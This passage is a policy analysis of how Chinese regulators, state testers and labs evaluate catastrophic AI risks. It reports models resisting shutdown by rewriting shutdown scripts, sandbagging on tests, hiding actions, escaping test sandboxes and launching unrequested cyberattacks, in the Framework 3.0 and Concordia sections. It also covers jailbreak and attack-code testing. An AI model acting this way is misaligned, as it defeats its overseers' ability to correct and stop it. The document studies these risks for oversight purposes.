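Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did best on current harms, where they beat Meta. This area covers general safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, safety incidents and military use. It includes things Chinese regulators already check, such as whether companies label AI-generated content, but it does not measure political censorship. All three Chinese companies failed the risk assessment area, which is mostly about dangerous capabilities. One would expect this pattern if developers put most of their effort into the risks regulators ask about, but three companies are too few to prove it.

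The F grades in risk assessment show a lack of public evidence more clearly than a lack of testing. The six indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task, and outside checks before release. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not return the survey, so reviewers would have missed any private tests. Z.ai returned it and still got an F, so it is less likely that reviewers overlooked a large testing programme there.

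The index's evidence also ends before recent changes such as the GLM-5.3 delay, and it did not grade Moonshot or ByteDance. A few indicators measure cooperation with campaigners more than safety. For example, companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia tests the models themselves. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia's monitor covers 47 leading models and five kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score, each combining several benchmarks.

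Many Chinese researchers judge such results against a "45-degree line". Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed in 2024 that safety should rise in step with capability. On a chart of safety against capability, a model whose safety keeps up with its capability is on or above the diagonal. In Concordia's results, proprietary models tend to be on or above the line, while open-weight models tend to fall below it.

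Most of the proprietary models are American and most of the open-weight ones are Chinese, so it is hard to separate the effects of nationality and open release in the chart. The host also argued that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead. Anthropic sponsored the episode, which is a reason for caution about its praise for the company. But the American research group FAR.AI ranked developers similarly on resistance to jailbreaks, with OpenAI and Anthropic first, Google and xAI behind them, and Chinese models last.

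Concordia's reports also track changes over time. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest risk index recorded so far rose over a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These record values can't fall, and a single risky model can raise them, so the trend for a typical model may be different. The risk indices of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, for instance, peaked early and then fell, while those of the GPT and Claude families stayed consistently low.

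In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A company can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more requests, which Chinese developers already know how to do from their content-security work. Refusal training does much less to stop an agent from deceiving its user or exceeding its permissions.

In August Concordia reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the monitor a month earlier, so new tests may explain part of the increase.

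### Tests of weights and tests of services

Results also depend on whether testers use the published weights or the developer's service. Concordia uses the developer's API where possible, so its scores include the effect of any filter that runs there. The consumer app may have further checks. Tests of downloaded weights leave out these filters, and DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests of R1 showed that filters can change results greatly.

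American government tests have focused on Chinese open-weight models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has released five reports on these models since January 2025, according to Just Security, a site on law and national security. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. If the testers ran the model without any safeguards that DeepSeek adds to its own chatbot, this result would overstate the danger from the chatbot.

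For catastrophic misuse, though, testing the bare weights is more relevant than testing the app. An ordinary user takes whatever the app provides, but a person planning an attack can choose the version without a filter. The size of the largest models reduces the risk from impulsive individuals, who could hardly run one at home, but a criminal group or a foreign government could rent the hardware.

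### Why companies publish so little

The Cognitive Revolution's host made a best guess that Chinese companies have not published the safety frameworks pledged in Seoul because they see safety standards as the government's job. Companies talk to the regulator every week, and publishing their own standards might look disrespectful. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index saw the same deference at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, but criticised it as "complete passivity" in the face of highly advanced AI.

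This explanation fits how companies treat content security. Before launch, they give the CAC a long assessment report that the public normally never sees. A company could be equally private about tests for biological weapons, so thin disclosure alone is poor evidence that it does no testing. But deference does not explain why some companies signed the Seoul commitments, unless they changed their minds or did not expect anyone to enforce them. The explanation also works only if the government sets a standard. The filing review tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns, as Concordia AI noted in its review of 2024, and state testers had only begun to add frontier risks.

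Another reason is that start-ups believe they are following a path others have already tested. If OpenAI or Anthropic released a similarly capable model months ago and nothing terrible happened, a Chinese company may conclude that its own model is safe enough. The host compared this to Meta's reasoning when it published the weights of its Llama models, and thought Meta had so far been right.

The argument has weakened as Chinese models have improved. The host put the gap with the leading American models at roughly nine months, and Lawfare cites a joint American and British evaluation that found Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind. A shorter gap leaves less time for problems to appear. American companies have also stopped releasing everything they build. Anthropic restricted its Mythos system after the system found thousands of unknown software flaws, so the public never tested that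 level of ability as the argument assumes. Even widely available American models usually ran behind safeguards and account checks, so their safety records are little evidence of what would happen if anyone could download a similar model without them.

The explanation critics stress most is the priority given to political content. Lawfare describes Chinese AI regulation as strict but focused on protecting the Party's control of information. A company cannot launch a chatbot that fails on political questions, but it may face no penalty for skipping a biological weapons test. Most managers with a small safety team and a deadline would deal with the political questions first.

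This explains where companies put their effort better than why they say so little about catastrophic risk, because they disclose little about their political filtering too. It may also fit the past better than the present, since the host found that by mid-2026 companies felt they had content largely under control and were far more worried about agents. Politics could even push regulators towards stricter rules on cyber risks. Lawfare expects regulators to eventually restrict very capable open-weight models, because hackers will use the models in ways that embarrass the Party.

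Money and computing power probably matter as well. The host had the impression that established companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Ant Group did more safety work than start-ups, perhaps because they had more to lose or could more easily afford it. Advanced chips are scarce in China, and a start-up that uses them for safety testing has fewer left for training. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* lists safety evaluation among the uses affected by the shortage.

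Job advertisements might reveal how many people do this work, but the largest recent study of them did not report on safety jobs. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, used ads from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba to compare the companies' interest in areas such as coding, robotics and companion chatbots. The lack of data on safety jobs does not mean the companies were not hiring for safety, and ByteDance had been advertising for safety evaluators and red-teamers since at least 2025.

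## Whether Chinese rules and tests are extending to catastrophic risks

TC260 included catastrophic risks in its safety standard for chatbots in 2024, then took them out. In the February 2024 version, it asked providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also asked them to watch for people using their models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it set no test or pass mark for these risks, so a company could not fail on them.

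The final text from April 2025, which provincial offices use when they review chatbots, has no such passage. TC260 kept the 31 risks, and the closest provisions are the ban on content that endangers national security and the inspections for backdoors. TC260 had already covered the subject in its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) that the framework is non-binding guidance and that the risks it covers include weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

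### Binding rules, voluntary guidance and drafts

The newer documents differ a lot in legal force:

| Document | Date | Status | Subjects beyond forbidden content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI | September 2025 | Voluntary | AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models, backdoors |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Binding | AI risk monitoring and assessment, in general terms |
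| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | February 2026 | Voluntary | Deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse |
| AI ethics review measures | April 2026 | Binding | Review of research projects before they start |
| Rules on human-like AI companions | In force since July 2026 | Binding | Users in crisis, protection of minors |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Voluntary | Loss of control, deception of testers, autonomous cyberattacks |
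| Cybercrime law | Not in force | Draft | Monitoring duties |

The CAC and four other agencies issued the AI companion rules on 10 April 2026. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the rules cover services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", but not tutoring bots or office assistants. If a user talks about suicide, the company must take steps to help and notify a guardian or emergency contact. An earlier draft would have required a person to take over the conversation. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need their parents' consent to use an AI companion.

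An AI companion can harm a lonely user without writing a forbidden sentence, so a company has to examine how the system behaves over weeks of conversation, which goes well beyond checking keyword lists. But the companion rules still address harm to individual users, and a company could comply fully without knowing whether its model can help someone make a pathogen.

The ethics review measures may matter more for catastrophic risks, because they apply before the filing procedure begins. Companies, universities and research institutes must set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed, and experts must also review some high-risk projects. It is unclear whether a committee would ask about biological weapons or loss of control. CAICT and another standards institute planned to write the detailed risk assessment standards after the measures came out.

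A broader AI law does not seem close. Legal scholars have published three competing proposals, and Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the State Council, China's cabinet, to have the power to suspend development of systems that threaten human survival. But two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a comprehensive law, partly on the grounds that it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has been in no hurry to issue more binding rules and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates to the framework.

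### TC260's working group and Framework 3.0

TC260 set up a working group for AI safety, WG9, on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group that also dealt with quantum computing had done most of this work. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT and the national computer emergency response centre, as well as from a state security-testing centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Concordia AI has since joined the group.

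At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", as Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China reported. TC260's priorities for 2026 are more practical:

- grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature companies' AI security is
- human-like interactive services
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- protection of data and personal information

None of these titles refers to biological weapons. The work on agents could partly address loss of control. TC260 has published a 90-page report on agents that describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are everyday, such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, but the report also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

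TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) deals with loss of control much more directly. TC260 released it on 14 September, after drafting it under the CAC's guidance with two specialist cyberspace bodies, research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua. In the preface, TC260 raises the possibility that AI systems that improve themselves could develop faster than people can predict or control. It also calls for research on shared principles for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The dangers it describes include models that:

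- rewrite or disable a shutdown script so that they can continue a task
- deliberately perform worse when they detect a test, or hide what they have done
- break out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score
- launch a cyberattack that nobody asked for, as a way of completing a legitimate task

These cases show that TC260, the body behind the content standard, knows about failures that a content filter would miss. It takes several of the cases from industry reports and other people's research, so they are not evidence that it has run such tests itself.

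In the new version, TC260 also points out that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that a developer cannot repair every copy at once. The previous version already included misuse of open models, but the Carnegie Endowment found its technical response "unsatisfying" because it consisted of stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another.

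Framework 3.0 is voluntary, but it could still affect companies. In 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television report, legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. The content standard, which is also formally voluntary, gained practical force in a similar way.

Senior officials have also begun to talk about catastrophic risks. Xi Jinping referred to loss of control in a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, this was the first known time he had applied the phrase specifically to AI. The experts were unsure how far China's leaders share foreign researchers' worries about AI systems with goals of their own. On 10 September, Concordia AI reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology.

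### What CAICT tests

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The first version covered a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", which are closer to loss of control than to forbidden content. The results CAICT published during 2025 were narrower, covering hallucinations (facts that a model makes up) and the safety of models that write code.

The coding tests covered 15 open models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results. Buyers therefore cannot tell which two models were rated high-risk, and the developers face little public pressure to fix them.

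Even so, these tests do measure a dangerous ability. According to AI Safety in China, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do harm without any changes. If the attempts were independent, a non-expert who tried five times would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.673⁵). The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks, and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

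In its November 2025 safety report, CAICT ranked risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it was and how mature the technology was. It gave loss of control over human-level AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered this extremely severe but unlikely in the near future. The report did not discuss CBRN risks, although CAICT's president had spoken publicly about their importance. CAICT also observed that foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious users, while Chinese testers look more at whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

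Three months later, CAICT added frontier safety to its benchmark. The new category covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT also added tests for agents and for sectors such as energy and finance. This is a clear change in what a state tester considers part of its job. However, the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new subjects, and CAICT had not made clear when it would test the rest and publish the results. Companies register voluntarily and can receive a certificate.

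The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely generated harmful content, but many still had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. This is what one would expect if developers had trained their models carefully to avoid forbidden answers but much less to avoid forbidden actions.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and other outside testers

The most detailed Chinese method for testing catastrophic risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, first published in July 2025, sets yellow lines for each danger as early warnings and red lines for outcomes that developers should not accept. One red line for biology is making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.

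Before training, a developer that follows the framework predicts the new model's abilities from how earlier models improved with size. It then tests the finished model, for example with questions about hazardous biology and practical laboratory research. If the model gets close to a yellow line, the developer adds protection and oversight before going further. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to restrict its release or stop developing it.

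The laboratory tested leading models in seven areas for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). None crossed a red line, and none reached a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most reached the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people. The cyber result is out of date because Chinese models have since become much better at hacking, but the exercise showed that a Chinese institute could run such tests.

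In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society collection, Paul Triolo describes the laboratory as perhaps China's most technically capable tester of frontier models. It trains large models, so its staff know how to work with unfinished models and their internal activity. It also runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks. But training models also makes it a competitor of the companies whose models it would test. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally demand a company's model before launch, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve the model.

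*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) presents a set of frontier risk tests led by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Triolo credits this institute with pushing Chinese research towards catastrophic and even existential risks. Researchers at Tsinghua University work on international testing standards. A team at Fudan University has built software that creates test environments for agents. In its tests, weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised harmful actions as legitimate behaviour. China therefore has people who can do this work, but they are mostly in institutes and universities, outside the system that approves chatbots.

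### Could the filing system test for catastrophic risks?

Zhang and colleagues argue that China could build on its existing rules to address catastrophic risks. They accept that these rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. But companies already have to assess their models before launch, monitor them afterwards and respond to incidents, and the content standard shows that regulators are willing to set numerical limits. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks as well. Each leading developer would also need a policy that commits it in advance to specific safeguards if a model becomes too capable. They define a catastrophe as an event that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

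This would give China an advantage over countries that have to create an approval process from nothing. It could also build on the existing compliance staff and their regular contact with the CAC. An invented example shows how a company might go through an expanded filing:

1. Biologists test whether a new model can correct mistakes in laboratory procedures for growing viruses. It does better than the regulator's warning level.
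2. The company adds a biology filter and stricter account checks, and tests them with jailbreaks.
3. Compliance staff include the results in the safety assessment report for the provincial office.
4. The CAC asks a specialist institute to repeat the most important tests.
5. The CAC issues a filing number for the service, on condition that the company reports any serious attempts at misuse.

Compliance staff already do similar work when they retest filters and write reports, but the biologists, the warning level and the specialist institute would be new.

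The content standard samples a model's answers and counts how many are acceptable, which does not measure what the model can do. Suppose two models refuse every question about making viruses more contagious, but one knows almost nothing about viruses and the other knows as much as an expert. Both would get a perfect score on a refusal test, but if someone then trained away the refusals, only the expert model would be dangerous. To measure capability, testers have to get past the refusals or use questions that reveal the same knowledge without triggering them. For agents, they also have to let the model run code, use tools and make several attempts.

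Regulators could add such tests to the filing without changing the rest of the procedure, so this objection is strong against the current question banks but weaker against the proposal. The change would still be larger than adding a 32nd risk to the list. According to Zhang Linghan, a law professor who advised on the 2023 Measures, Chinese rules do not require regular red teaming of frontier models and rely mainly on researchers to behave ethically and report to the government.

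Content reviewers are not trained to judge whether a technical answer would help someone make a weapon. Evaluating a frontier model can also require access to its weights and training process, which a content vendor calling an API does not have. Companies could hire specialists or send the hardest tests to outside institutes, and leave monitoring and record-keeping to existing staff. This would probably work for a few leading developers but would be much harder for all the companies that file services each year. Most of those companies do not train frontier models, so regulators could limit the expensive tests to a small group.

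Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the Asia Society collection, reported after the July 2026 conference that Chinese regulators still focused mainly on information security and political content. He said that people close to the regulators paid comparatively little attention to CBRN misuse, and that loss of control was largely absent from companies' priorities. Triolo was more hopeful after the same conference and thought the Chinese understanding of *anquan* was beginning to change. The accounts are compatible because Triolo's evidence comes mostly from research institutes and standards bodies, while Graylin was describing regulators and companies.

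Graylin also found that developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. If the government asks only about content, few companies will do more on their own. Adding government tests for catastrophic risks would help, since the companies are used to meeting official requirements.

The main obstacle is therefore that authority and expertise belong to different institutions. The CAC can delay a launch, but its review concentrates on content, while Shanghai AI Laboratory can test for dangerous abilities but apparently cannot demand access. TC260's working group is the most plausible link between them, because Zhou Bowen leads both the laboratory and the group. If the group wrote a standard for dangerous capabilities and the CAC began to expect it in filings, testing that is now voluntary could become hard to avoid. TC260's published priorities for 2026 do not include such a standard.

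### Models that leave the filter behind

Open weights are a harder problem because the filing covers a service, and even an excellent test at that stage would not stop a developer from publishing the same model for download. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress that a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot take an open one back. They add that even fine-tuning for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken a model's safety training.

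Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote this framework and published it in November as a companion to Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, which is now in its second version. The two organisations recommend lower warning levels for open models, because no service filter will be there to reduce some of the risk. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

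Concordia's own test raises some doubt about that exclusion. In late November, it found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This suggests that a provider's safeguards can help with more than forbidden content, but anyone who runs the downloaded model without adding safeguards gets the higher rate. This is a single result for one model, and the test may not resemble ordinary use.

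There are two practical responses to the problem of open weights. One is to rely on protection that stays in the model, for example by filtering training data. Companies already filter it for political content, and Moonshot removed hacking material from the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The other is to review the weights separately from the service, as Z.ai in effect did when it delayed publishing GLM-5.3.

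On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages systemic risks. Under this policy, approval for its app and API no longer counts as approval to publish a model's weights, which now requires a separate review. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reports the restrictions. DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open model available and with leading closed ones. It also refers to the red lines from the Shanghai AI Laboratory framework, which gives a voluntary framework from a state-backed institute some influence over a major commercial developer. But DeepSeek wrote the policy and will apply it itself, and comparing new models with the best open model allows more dangerous releases as other companies publish stronger ones.

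The government has not created an equivalent step. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, found that China cannot adequately assess the risks of open models or track their spread, and proposed a permanent centre to do so. They did not think open models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin in July that they had faced no pressure to keep their weights closed.
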